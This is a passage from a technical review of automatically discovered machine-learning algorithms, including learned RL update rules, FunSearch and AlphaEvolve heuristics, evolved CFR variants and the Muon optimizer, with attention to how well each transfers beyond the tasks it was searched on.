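LPG was trained on 15 small environments. In ten grid worlds, the agent collected objects worth +1 or −1. In five "delayed chains", the first action decided whether the agent would receive +1 or −1 at the end, up to 50 steps later. LPG beat A2C on most of these environments. It exceeded human scores on 14 of 57 Atari games but did worse than A2C overall. It beat A2C on Tutankham, learned slowly on Breakout and got stuck early on Yars' Revenge. It was surprising that LPG could learn Atari at all, since it had trained mostly on problems small enough to solve with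 a lookup table. But its advantage over A2C didn't carry over to Atari, so the result doesn't count as transfer in the sense used here.

LPG also partly rediscovered value functions. On new grid worlds, a small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from a standard value function. A version that was given a ready-made value function and learned only $\hat\pi$ did much worse than LPG on the training environments.

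The Atari games were not entirely held out. Oh and colleagues chose the final rule and its settings based on scores on Breakout and Boxing, and added a correction term to the update because it helped slightly on Atari. Two games out of 57 can't explain the overall result, but the target domain influenced the design, as it did with Celo2.

### Which toy environments help

The number of Atari games on which LPG beat humans rose with the size of the training set, and adding the delayed chains helped a lot. However, the comparison covered only three training sets, which differed in both the number and the kind of environments.

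Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, separated the two factors. They trained LPG on sets of random grid worlds, varying the number in each set, and tested each version on four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection. Scores rose significantly with the number of grid worlds. But training on five grid worlds that people had designed to involve chance and delayed consequences worked better than training on 64 random ones.

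Jackson and colleagues then automated the choice of training tasks. On each grid world, they trained one agent with LPG and another with A2C, and compared their returns. If A2C's return was much higher, they took the task to be one that a known rule can learn and LPG can't yet. Training on sets of such tasks worked better than training on random sets at every size, though the advantage shrank as the sets grew. Their full method, GROOVE, keeps returning to these tasks during training. It beat LPG on 39 of the 57 Atari games and lost on 17, but fell short of the best hand-made rules.

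Measuring the gap to perfect play instead of to A2C gave worse results on all four MinAtar games. The researchers suspect that this measure favours artificially difficult tasks. A good proxy for this purpose is therefore hard for the current rule but learnable by another.

### DiscoRL: Atari as the training set

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, develops the same idea with much harder training tasks. Its agents also make predictions with no preset meaning, and discovery works as follows:

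1. Hundreds of agents play in parallel, each in its own environment.
2. A *meta-network*, which starts with random weights, reads their actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets for each agent's policy and predictions.
3. The agents adjust their weights to bring their outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the agents now play and uses a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network.
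5. At the end, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The team first ran this on 57 Atari games to produce a rule called Disco57. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper, Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of the results, and beat earlier hand-designed rules. On the usual scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The outer loop had used these same games, so the score doesn't measure transfer.

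The evidence for transfer comes from games that Disco57 had never trained on: ProcGen, whose levels are randomly generated; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or competed with the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including unseen ones with observations and actions very different from those in training. It also worked for agents with far more weights and training data than those in the discovery runs.

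For Disco103, the team added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, to the training environments. ProcGen can no longer test transfer for this rule, so the fair comparison is on Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. Disco103 was the stronger rule overall. It was trained on more environments than Disco57, and they were also more varied and more complex, so comparing these two rules alone can't show which difference mattered.

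DiscoRL therefore provides little evidence about toy proxies, since it was trained on Atari, which was LPG's target. Its training horizon was also realistic. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), DiscoRL's agents trained for 20 to 200 million steps during discovery, and the published Atari evaluation used 200 million, so short-horizon bias should be small. Disco57 reached its best version after about 34 billion steps of play, only 3.4 times as many as LPG used. But discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours, which is 320 times LPG's core-hours, and on newer chips. Most of the extra compute probably went into larger agents and more complex games.

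A cleaner test of breadth comes from a different kind of search. Goldie and colleagues, whose benchmark for AI research agents appeared in the first section, had a language model improve an agent's instructions 30 times, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The number of updates was always the same, so only the variety of tasks changed. They then measured how well the agent's algorithms worked on hidden datasets:

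| Tasks used to tune the instructions | Elo, familiar fields | Elo, new fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1067 | 1024 |

Variety helped in both cases, though the gain in new fields is small compared with the uncertainty. Scores on the datasets the agent could see did not improve consistently with variety, so they would have been poor predictors of the benefit.

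### Cheap games for the same method

Gaspard tested whether DiscoRL's method could work with environments that need less compute, using 16 games made from random neural networks. In each game, one network computes the next state, another sets a preferred action for every state, and a third scores the state that follows. The agent loses reward whenever it departs from the preferred action. Discovery took about 616 GPU-hours.

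The resulting rule, GREMLIN, worked almost as well as DQN on games of this kind. DQN is a standard hand-made rule that learns the value of each action. On four new games from the same generator, GREMLIN closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It did much worse on six tasks designed by people. These are average returns for five agents after 4 million steps:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
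|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. The generated games give feedback at every step and always end after 128 steps, whereas in Acrobot the agent has to build up momentum before it gets any benefit. Results on new games from the same generator therefore greatly overstated how well GREMLIN generalizes. There was only one discovery run, on 16 games, so it's unclear whether more games or longer training would fix this.

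Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, even though its training had included all four Atari games among them. The agents here were small, read the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for at most a fifth as long as those in DiscoRL's discovery runs. The learned rules also shared one fixed learning rate. The result suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on conditions like those it trained under, but it doesn't contradict the published Atari scores.

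*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) applies Disco103 to a navigation task in which several agents learn to cooperate, a setting not used to discover the rule. Disco103 was behind MAPPO, a hand-made rule for such tasks, after 131,000 training steps but ahead after about a million. It may need long runs to show its advantage because it was discovered over long runs.

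### Evolved loss functions

DiscoRL's meta-network is hard to interpret. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for short formulas instead, using the same kind of evolution as the later Lion project. DQN's network outputs $Q(s,a)$, the predicted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and its loss is

$$\delta^2, \qquad \delta = Q(s_t,a_t) - Y_t, \qquad Y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1},a),$$

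where $Q_{\text{targ}}$ is an older copy of the network. Each candidate in the search is a replacement for this loss, built from up to 20 operations.

Every new candidate first had to learn CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Only candidates that scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 went on to harder tasks. The worst candidates drop the pole quickly, so their episodes are short and testing them takes the least compute. By the end of the search, about 70% of proposals repeated earlier programs and the CartPole test removed about 40% of the rest, so only about 18% of proposals needed a full evaluation.

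This differs from the funnel in the Lion project because the first test here is much too easy to rank good candidates. It only has to detect broken ones, and a toy task can do that well even if it can't show which of two working rules is better.

Co-Reyes and colleagues ran one search from random formulas with CartPole as the only task, so the easy task also determined which formula won. The search found DQN's loss without the discount $\gamma$. When they added Lunar Lander, the search found the standard loss, with the discount. Both searches reached the maximum score on their training tasks, so CartPole scores couldn't distinguish the two formulas.

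The best-known result, DQNReg, came from a search that started with DQN and trained on three small grid worlds after the CartPole test:

$$L = \delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The extra term pushes every estimate down. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero gives $Q = Y - 0.05$, so each estimate settles 0.05 below its target. Targets contain later estimates, so the shortfalls add up. Over 20 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, they come to about 0.9, nearly the full reward of 1 for completing a typical grid world. Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the true values. Lower estimates can help because DQN picks the highest of several noisy estimates and so tends to overestimate returns. Researchers already knew about this overestimation and had designed other rules to correct it.

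DQNReg then did well on four Atari games:

| Game | DQN | Double DQN | PPO | DQNReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 735 | 2,098 | 2,390 |
| Bowling | 50 | 68 | 40 | 81 |
| Boxing | 88 | 92 | 95 | 100 |
| Road Runner | 39,544 | 44,127 | 35,466 | 65,516 |

The comparison probably overstates DQNReg's advantage. The baseline scores come from other papers, which used their own training set-ups, while DQNReg's score is from its best snapshot during training. The comparison also covers only four games, while LPG was tested on 57. The experiment is good evidence that a formula found without images can work on images, but weaker evidence of how large its advantage is. The constant 0.1 may need adjusting, because a fixed shortfall matters more when rewards are small. Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest tuning it for each environment.

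### Ways of learning a rule

LPG, DiscoRL and DQNReg differ in both what the search could change and how it worked. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, chose several parts of a learning rule and tried different ways of learning each one:

- **Black-box learning** trains a neural network to do the job, mostly with evolution strategies.
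- **Black-box distillation** trains a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first.
- **Symbolic distillation** fits a formula to the first network's outputs.
- **Language-model proposal** gives OpenAI's o3-mini a known algorithm to improve and reports each new version's score back to it. This typically takes tens of candidates, whereas evolution takes thousands.

The training tasks for all but LPG and one optimizer with memory were either Ant (a simulated four-legged robot) or four MinAtar games. The new tasks included other robots, CartPole and a version of Crafter. Each evaluation used 16 random seeds, but the team ran each search only once.

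The clearest trade-off appeared with a part of PPO, a widely used rule that discourages large changes to the policy. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let $A$ be how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO subtracts the penalty

$$\max\!\big(0,\ [\rho - \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)]\,A\big)$$

from the gain $\rho A$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $A = 1.4$, making the action 1.5 times as likely incurs a penalty of $0.3 \times 1.4 = 0.42$. This cancels everything gained by going beyond a factor of 1.2.

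When the search had to replace this penalty, the language model's versions did significantly worse than all the others on the training tasks but best on the new ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to how close those versions were to PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks. The black-box network also started near PPO's penalty, so a good starting point alone wasn't enough. The network presumably moved further from it to suit the training tasks, while the language model made only small changes and tried far fewer candidates.

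Another possible reason is that the team tuned the settings for the language model's starting algorithm separately in each environment, including the new ones, and a rule close to PPO would benefit from settings that suit PPO. Running unmodified PPO with the same settings would test this. If it did equally well on the new tasks, the language model's changes would have contributed nothing to generalization.

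The results for learned optimizers also fit the closeness explanation. For an optimizer with memory, the language model started from Adam, and its best version, found early, was very similar to Adam. That version beat the black-box network on new tasks, but later attempts to use more of the available inputs made it much worse. For a simple optimizer with few inputs, the language model started from SGD and did best on both training and new tasks. It also started from SGD for a more complicated optimizer without memory, but failed on both because it couldn't make effective use of the many extra inputs. The team didn't try the language model on LPG because there was no suitable known algorithm to start from.

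Simplicity alone doesn't seem to make an optimizer generalize. Symbolic distillation rarely helped, although Chen and colleagues had expected simple formulas like Lion to generalize better, and two of the optimizers it produced gave invalid numbers on new tasks. Distilling a network into another of the same size worked better and often brought small gains on new tasks.

### How much depends on the starting code

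Starting from a strong algorithm also leaves less to discover. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model evolve the code of three standard algorithms, with a separate search for most tasks. For one of them, SAC, they ran two searches on each of nine simulated-robot tasks, one starting from their own implementation and the other from stronger open-source code. The median gain was 20% when starting from their own code and 2.6% when starting from the open-source code. On four of the nine tasks, the unevolved open-source code beat the version evolved from their own code.

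These gains are on the tasks used for the search, and the final choice among five candidates relied on only three random seeds, so some of the smallest gains may be due to luck. Li and colleagues also report that some evolved programs worked on unseen tasks. This would count as transfer only if the programs beat the strong open-source version on those tasks, because a large gain over weak code may only recover improvements people had already made.

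## Heuristics evolved by language models on small problem instances

The searches that produced Lion and DQNReg changed programs at random. A language model trained on human code can propose changes that are more likely to work. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which uses such a model to evolve one short function in an otherwise human-written program. FunSearch found a rule for packing items into bins that works on much longer lists of items than those in the search, but only if the items' sizes are similar to those in the search.

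### The FunSearch loop

The user supplies the surrounding program, a first version of the function, and an evaluator that scores it. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third version with no body.
3. The language model writes the body.
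4. The evaluator runs the new function on a fixed set of problem instances. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise adds it to the database with its score.

FunSearch's database consists of ten separate populations. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five populations whose best functions score lowest and restarts each from a top function in one of the other five. A typical result took about a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model.

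The language model matters a great deal in FunSearch. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that the team also tried random mutations in place of the language model on one mathematical problem. These did clearly worse even after 50 million programs, although the team had designed them with FunSearch's best programs in mind.

### Packing six items by hand

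In *online bin packing*, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual rule, *best fit*, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

For one set of benchmarks, bins hold 150 units and items have random whole-number sizes from 20 to 100. The search used 20 lists with 120 items each. Its best function is a chain of eleven conditions, but Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, show that it amounts to this:

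- If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, use the bin with the tightest fit.
- Otherwise, use the first bin in which it would leave more than 21 units free, opening a new one if necessary.

The function therefore never leaves a gap of between 8 and 21 units. Most such gaps are useless, because no item is smaller than 20. Here are both rules on six items:

| Item | Best fit | Evolved rule |
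|---|---|---|
| 80 | opens bin 1, 70 left | opens bin 1, 70 left |
| 52 | bin 1, 18 left | opens bin 2, 98 left |
| 66 | opens bin 2, 84 left | bin 1, 4 left |
| 95 | opens bin 3, 55 left | bin 2, 3 left |
| 60 | bin 2, 24 left | opens bin 3, 90 left |
| 88 | opens bin 4, 62 left | bin 3, 2 left |

Best fit needs four bins and the evolved rule needs three because they place the second item differently. Best fit puts it in bin 1, leaving 18 units that are never filled, while the evolved rule keeps bin 1 open for an item that fits better.

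That is risky, and these items were chosen so that it would work. If the list had been 80, 52, 100, 100, no later item would have filled the open bins, and the evolved rule would have used four bins where best fit would have used three.

### Why longer lists help

Romera-Paredes and colleagues picked the best functions using a second set of lists with 250 items, then tested the winner on new lists. They also ran a separate search for bins of 100 units and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve with an average here of about 40. That search used five lists of 5,000 items. The table gives the number of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, in percent:

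| Item sizes | Items per list | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| Uniform | 250 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| Uniform | 500 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 3.90 | 0.32 |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 3.79 | 0.03 |

For 1,000 uniform items, the minimum is about 400 bins, so best fit wastes about 20 and the evolved rule about 10.

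The evolved rule's advantage grows with the length of the list, from 0.5 percentage points at 120 uniform items to 2.5 at 1,000, whereas in most of the cases so far the advantage shrank on larger tasks. This is probably because the rule's only losses come at the end of a list, from bins it kept open for items that never came, while its savings build up throughout. A longer list also requires more decisions of the same kind, and the criteria for a good decision stay the same.

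The rule beats best fit only on fairly long lists. Herrmann and Pallez found that best fit was better on average below about 90 items, so the 120-item lists used in the search were only just long enough. If the search had used 60-item lists, the rule would have scored below best fit, which was the starting point. This dependence on list length resembles short-horizon bias in learned optimizers.

The results are also repeatable. FunSearch beat best fit in all ten further Weibull searches, with an average excess of 0.44% on lists of 10,000 items. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate implementation of this kind of search, which found a rule that matched FunSearch's 5.30% excess on the 120-item benchmark.

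### Other item sizes

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested how bin-packing rules perform when the items change. They ran five hand-made rules and five evolved by language models, three of them from FunSearch, on 6,064 lists of items from 12 collections. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million.

Best fit came first overall and lost on only two collections. FunSearch's rule for uniform sizes came second. Its Weibull rule came last on every collection, including one with Weibull sizes drawn using different parameters, and its overall excess was almost 20 times that of best fit (113.21 against 5.85). Sim and colleagues also repeated the original tests and got almost the same results as Romera-Paredes and colleagues, so the evolved rules do beat best fit on the kind of list they evolved on, but most do worse elsewhere.

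The uniform rule's second place is less impressive than it looks, because with large bins the rule behaves like *first fit*, another standard rule that works reasonably well almost everywhere. Its thresholds of 7 and 21 are fixed numbers that suit bins holding 150 units. If a bin holds 10,000 units, nearly every placement leaves more than 21 free, so the rule takes the first bin with room.

Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the evolved rules. This barely helped on the other collections, and they suggest that no amount of tuning could fix such specialized rules. But they tuned the constants on the original kinds of list, so the experiment doesn't show whether tuning on new kinds would help.

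Herrmann and Pallez come closer to testing that. They replaced the constants 7 and 21 with two adjustable thresholds, which they tuned for each distribution of item sizes. Tuning took minutes on a laptop, and the resulting rules beat best fit and the evolved rules on every distribution they tried. On the distributions FunSearch had trained on, the simple rules used 0.71% fewer bins than its uniform rule and 0.12% fewer than its Weibull rule.

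FunSearch's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Its rules beat best fit on long lists of items from a known distribution, even when the lists are up to 20 times longer than those in the search. But best fit has no settings to tune and doesn't use that distribution, so it is not a well-tuned baseline for this task. The evolved rules have no advantage over a baseline that is well tuned. FunSearch still deserves some credit, because Herrmann and Pallez derived their rule by studying the evolved ones, and they acknowledge that knowing a better rule existed probably helped them find theirs.

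But the Weibull rule was hard to learn from. Its code subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run the rule and compare its choices with those of a simpler rule to work out what it does. They found that it avoids gaps smaller than about 20 units, a number that doesn't appear in the code.

### Results that need checking only once

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It can rewrite whole files, including code that trains neural networks, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It can put candidates through increasingly difficult tests, much like the funnel in the Lion project. Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to run it on their own code with their own evaluator, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability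 with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, from 1969. The system evolved a program that searches for such methods numerically. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each method to the nearest integer or half-integer so that it could check exactly whether the method gives the right product.

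If the formulas agree, this check proves that the method works for every pair of 4-by-4 matrices and for larger matrices cut into a 4-by-4 grid of blocks. Applied recursively five times, the method multiplies 1,024-by-1,024 matrices using $48^5$ multiplications instead of $49^5$, about 10% fewer. There is no need to test its correctness on large matrices, but the proof doesn't establish whether it saves time on a particular chip.

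The proxy and the target are the same here, so $r = 1$ in the terms of the first section. Luck during the search does no harm either, because one valid solution is enough. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the record-breaking set of 512 points with no three in a line.

The value of AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centers depends on the jobs that arrive. Borg assigns these jobs to machines, which is a kind of bin packing with several resources at once. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which go to waste. VentureBeat calls these "stranded resources", and the evolved rule is meant to reduce them.

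Before Google put the scheduling rule into use, AlphaEvolve scored it in a simulator of Google's data centers based on past workloads, according to VentureBeat. Past workloads are a much closer proxy than lists of random numbers because they reproduce the mix of jobs the rule will handle. But success on past jobs doesn't guarantee success on future ones, so the important evidence comes from actual use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Unlike the count of 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm, this gain could shrink if the mix of jobs changes, and Google would then have to measure it again.

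### Learning rules for games with hidden information

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve on algorithms that learn to play games such as poker, in which players can't see everything. These algorithms are more complicated than bin-packing rules, which make one simple kind of decision. They scored each algorithm by the *exploitability* of the strategies it learned, meaning how much a player could gain, on average, by switching to the best possible reply. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero.

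In one search, AlphaEvolve started from a version of *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which learns by playing against itself. For every decision, CFR keeps a running total of each action's *regret*, or how much better the player would have done by choosing it. It plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays the first action 75% of the time, the second 25%, and never the third. Its final strategy is an average of its strategies over all rounds. AlphaEvolve could rewrite how regrets add up, how they turn into a strategy, and how the strategies are averaged.

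The search used four small games. Another 14 were held out, including larger versions of the same four:

| Game | In the search | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 3 players | 4 players |
| Leduc poker | 2 players | 3 players |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game | 4 cards | 5 cards |
| Liar's dice | 5 sides | 6 sides |

In a comparison with seven existing versions of CFR, the resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on the others. At least 11 of those wins must have been on held-out games, so the advantage transferred.

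Much of VAD-CFR's complexity nevertheless served only the search games. Li and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured the change in exploitability. Converted from their logarithmic scores, the typical factors are:

| Change to VAD-CFR | Search games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking of how much regrets fluctuate | × 7 | × 1.07 |
| No boost to new regrets | × 9 | × 1.6 |
| No forecast of the next regret | × 11 million | × 8 |
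| No special discounting of old regrets | × 16,000 | × 12 |
| No delay before averaging begins | × 180,000 | × 100 |
| Simplified version with only the last three parts | × 6 | × 0.76 |

Every part of VAD-CFR helped far more on the search games than on the held-out ones. The simplified version, WOP-CFR, was six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR on the search games but about a quarter less exploitable on the held-out games. Simplification seems to have improved results on new games, whereas Chen and colleagues could show only that simplifying Lion didn't reduce quality.

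After 100 rounds, WOP-CFR's discounting keeps 99.9% of an old positive regret at each step but only about 39% of a negative one, so an action that did badly early on gets another chance almost at once.

There are two reasons for caution about WOP-CFR. First, Li and colleagues chose which parts to keep partly by looking at results on the held-out games, so those games are no longer an independent test of the simplified version. They are still an independent test of VAD-CFR, which AlphaEvolve had already produced. Second, the delay before averaging, the most important part on held-out games, lasts exactly 500 rounds, so a run stopped after 400 would have no averaged strategy. Every algorithm ran for 1,000 rounds in both the search and the tests, so the tests show whether the algorithm works on larger games, but not whether it works over a different number of rounds.

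A second search improved *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method that builds a collection of strategies by repeatedly adding the best reply to a mixture of the existing ones. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the mixture, which produced SHOR-PSRO. Both SHOR-PSRO and a simplified version, PM-PSRO, ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12. They also beat every baseline on thousands of randomly generated games. These random games are better evidence for PM-PSRO because its design didn't depend on them.

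Each algorithm came from a single AlphaEvolve run, so it's unclear how often a search would do this well. The held-out games are also small, with fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations for the players, because exploitability is hard to compute exactly. Poker as people play it has far more. The held-out games belong to the same families as the games used in the search, except for a few such as Blotto and Battleship. The group's later *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests evolved game-playing methods much more broadly, on over 400 environments, including held-out games and games produced by a generator.

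## Muon: from speed contests to trillion-parameter models

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve automate the outer loop, but people can also run one themselves. In the speed contests that produced Muon, programmers compete to train a small network to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. In one contest, a CIFAR-10 classifier like the one in the first section has to reach 94% accuracy. In another, a language model has to match GPT-2 (small), the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Each attempt is an inner loop, and every record gives the next competitor a better starting point.

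Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. According to Muon's project page, it cut the CIFAR-10 training record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on an A100 and improved the GPT-2 training speed record by a factor of 1.35. Such contests offer some protection against weak baselines, because a new optimizer has to beat settings that other people have already tuned. They are also scored on time instead of steps, so better steps don't help if they take too long to compute. The runs are tiny, but Muon has since been scaled up, which required three changes to the optimizer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used it to train Kimi K2, a language model with about 8,000 times as many weights as GPT-2 (small).

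### Equalizing the directions of an update

AdamW treats a network's weights as separate numbers. Muon works on whole matrices, each of which turns a layer's inputs into its outputs. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, give the original rule as

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t = \text{orthogonalize}(M_t), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, O_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient for the matrix $W$ and $\mu$ is usually 0.95. Any matrix acts along a set of separate directions, and its *singular values* are its strengths along them. Orthogonalizing keeps the directions and sets every strength to 1. In symbols, it turns $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ into $UV^\top$.

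Computing this exactly is slow, so Muon approximates it with *Newton–Schulz iteration*. It divides $M$ by the root of the sum of its squared entries to get $X_0$, then repeats the following step five times:

$$X_k = aX_{k-1} + b\,(X_{k-1}X_{k-1}^\top)X_{k-1} + c\,(X_{k-1}X_{k-1}^\top)^2X_{k-1},$$

with $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. This needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very fast. Each step replaces every singular value $x$ with $ax + bx^3 + cx^5$.

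Take a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 0.2, which are also its singular values. Ordinary momentum would move the weights 20 times as far in one direction as in the other. Under Muon, the two values change as follows:

| | Large value | Small value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.2 |
| After division | 0.999 | 0.050 |
| Step 1 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Step 2 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Step 3 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Step 4 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
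| Step 5 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The results are nearly equal, though neither is exactly 1. The coefficients raise small values quickly but make the result less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that taking ten steps made the result more accurate but did not improve the model.

On a diagonal matrix, Lion's sign function would also make the two entries equal. The difference appears when the same two strengths belong to diagonal directions:

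$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1.9 \\ 1.9 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{sign}(M) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $M$ are again 4 and 0.2. The sign matrix has singular values 2 and 0, so Lion would lose the weaker direction, as would AdamW on its first step. Orthogonalization, the step Celo2 borrows, keeps both directions and gives them equal strength.

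Muon updates only the matrices in hidden layers. AdamW usually handles the rest, such as the embeddings and the output layer.

### Weight decay and update size

The original Muon had no weight decay. When Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI trained larger models on more text, Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank. The weights and the layers' outputs kept growing until they exceeded the range in which bf16, a 16-bit number format, is precise. The team added AdamW's weight-decay term and tested it by training a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount of text for that size. Muon learned faster at first without weight decay, but the version with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW.

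A speed contest would probably have missed this problem because it rewards fast early progress. A small model could have revealed it, but only in a much longer run.

The other change concerns the size of the updates. An orthogonalized matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns has $\min(A,B)$ singular values, all equal to 1, so its squared entries add up to $\min(A,B)$. Dividing by the number of entries, $AB$, and taking the root gives a typical entry of

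$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{AB}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}.$$

A typical entry in Muon's update is 0.031 for a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix and 0.016 for a 1,024-by-4,096 one, so weights in larger matrices move less at the same learning rate. Liu and colleagues multiply the update for each $A$-by-$B$ matrix by $0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}$, which makes a typical entry 0.2, about the same as in AdamW. Muon can then use the same learning rate and weight decay as AdamW.

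Researchers can find this problem in small runs or through algebra alone. The team tested the correction on an 800-million-weight model, making some of its matrices more elongated to exaggerate the effect. Scaling each matrix by its own shape gave a validation loss of 2.789, compared with 2.812 when using one factor for all. The team used both changes to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-weight model, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

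### Attention scores in Kimi K2

Another problem appeared in the attention layers of larger models. These layers multiply each token's *query* vector by the *key* vectors of other tokens to get scores, then exponentiate the scores to set each token's weight. A token that scores 10 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so one that leads all the others by several hundred points gets practically all of it.

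*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on its trillion-weight model, describes a trial run with 53 billion weights in which the largest attention score quickly passed 1,000. Scores this high usually cause loss spikes and sometimes make training diverge. The team saw such high scores more often with Muon than with AdamW.

Their remedy, QK-Clip, checks every attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel in a layer) after each update. If a head's largest score $S$ is above 100, QK-Clip multiplies both its query and key weights by $\sqrt{100/S}$. For a score of 400, both sets of weights halve, and the score falls to $400 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 100$. K2's attention layers need a slightly different version. K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. About 13% of its heads needed clipping at some point in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards.

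The team's explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that Muon is more likely than AdamW to reinforce directions in which the weights are already strong, because its updates are equally strong in all directions while AdamW's are strong in only a few. Attention scores depend on the product of query and key weights, so they would grow even faster when both sets of weights grow.

The team also trained a model with 3 billion weights, with and without QK-Clip, and the loss curves were practically the same. This is good evidence that clipping does no harm, but nothing in the unclipped model's loss indicated that a larger model would need it. The team saw the problem by tracking attention scores directly in a model one-twentieth the size of K2.

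There may be more such surprises. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports a side effect in models that, like K2, send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks.

### Speedups that shrink with size

K2 shows that Muon works at a trillion weights, but not how much it helps, because nobody trained a copy of K2 with AdamW. Liu and colleagues estimated the benefit from models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion weights. They tuned AdamW with a grid search, gave Muon the same settings, and concluded that Muon needs 52% of AdamW's compute, a speedup of about 1.9.

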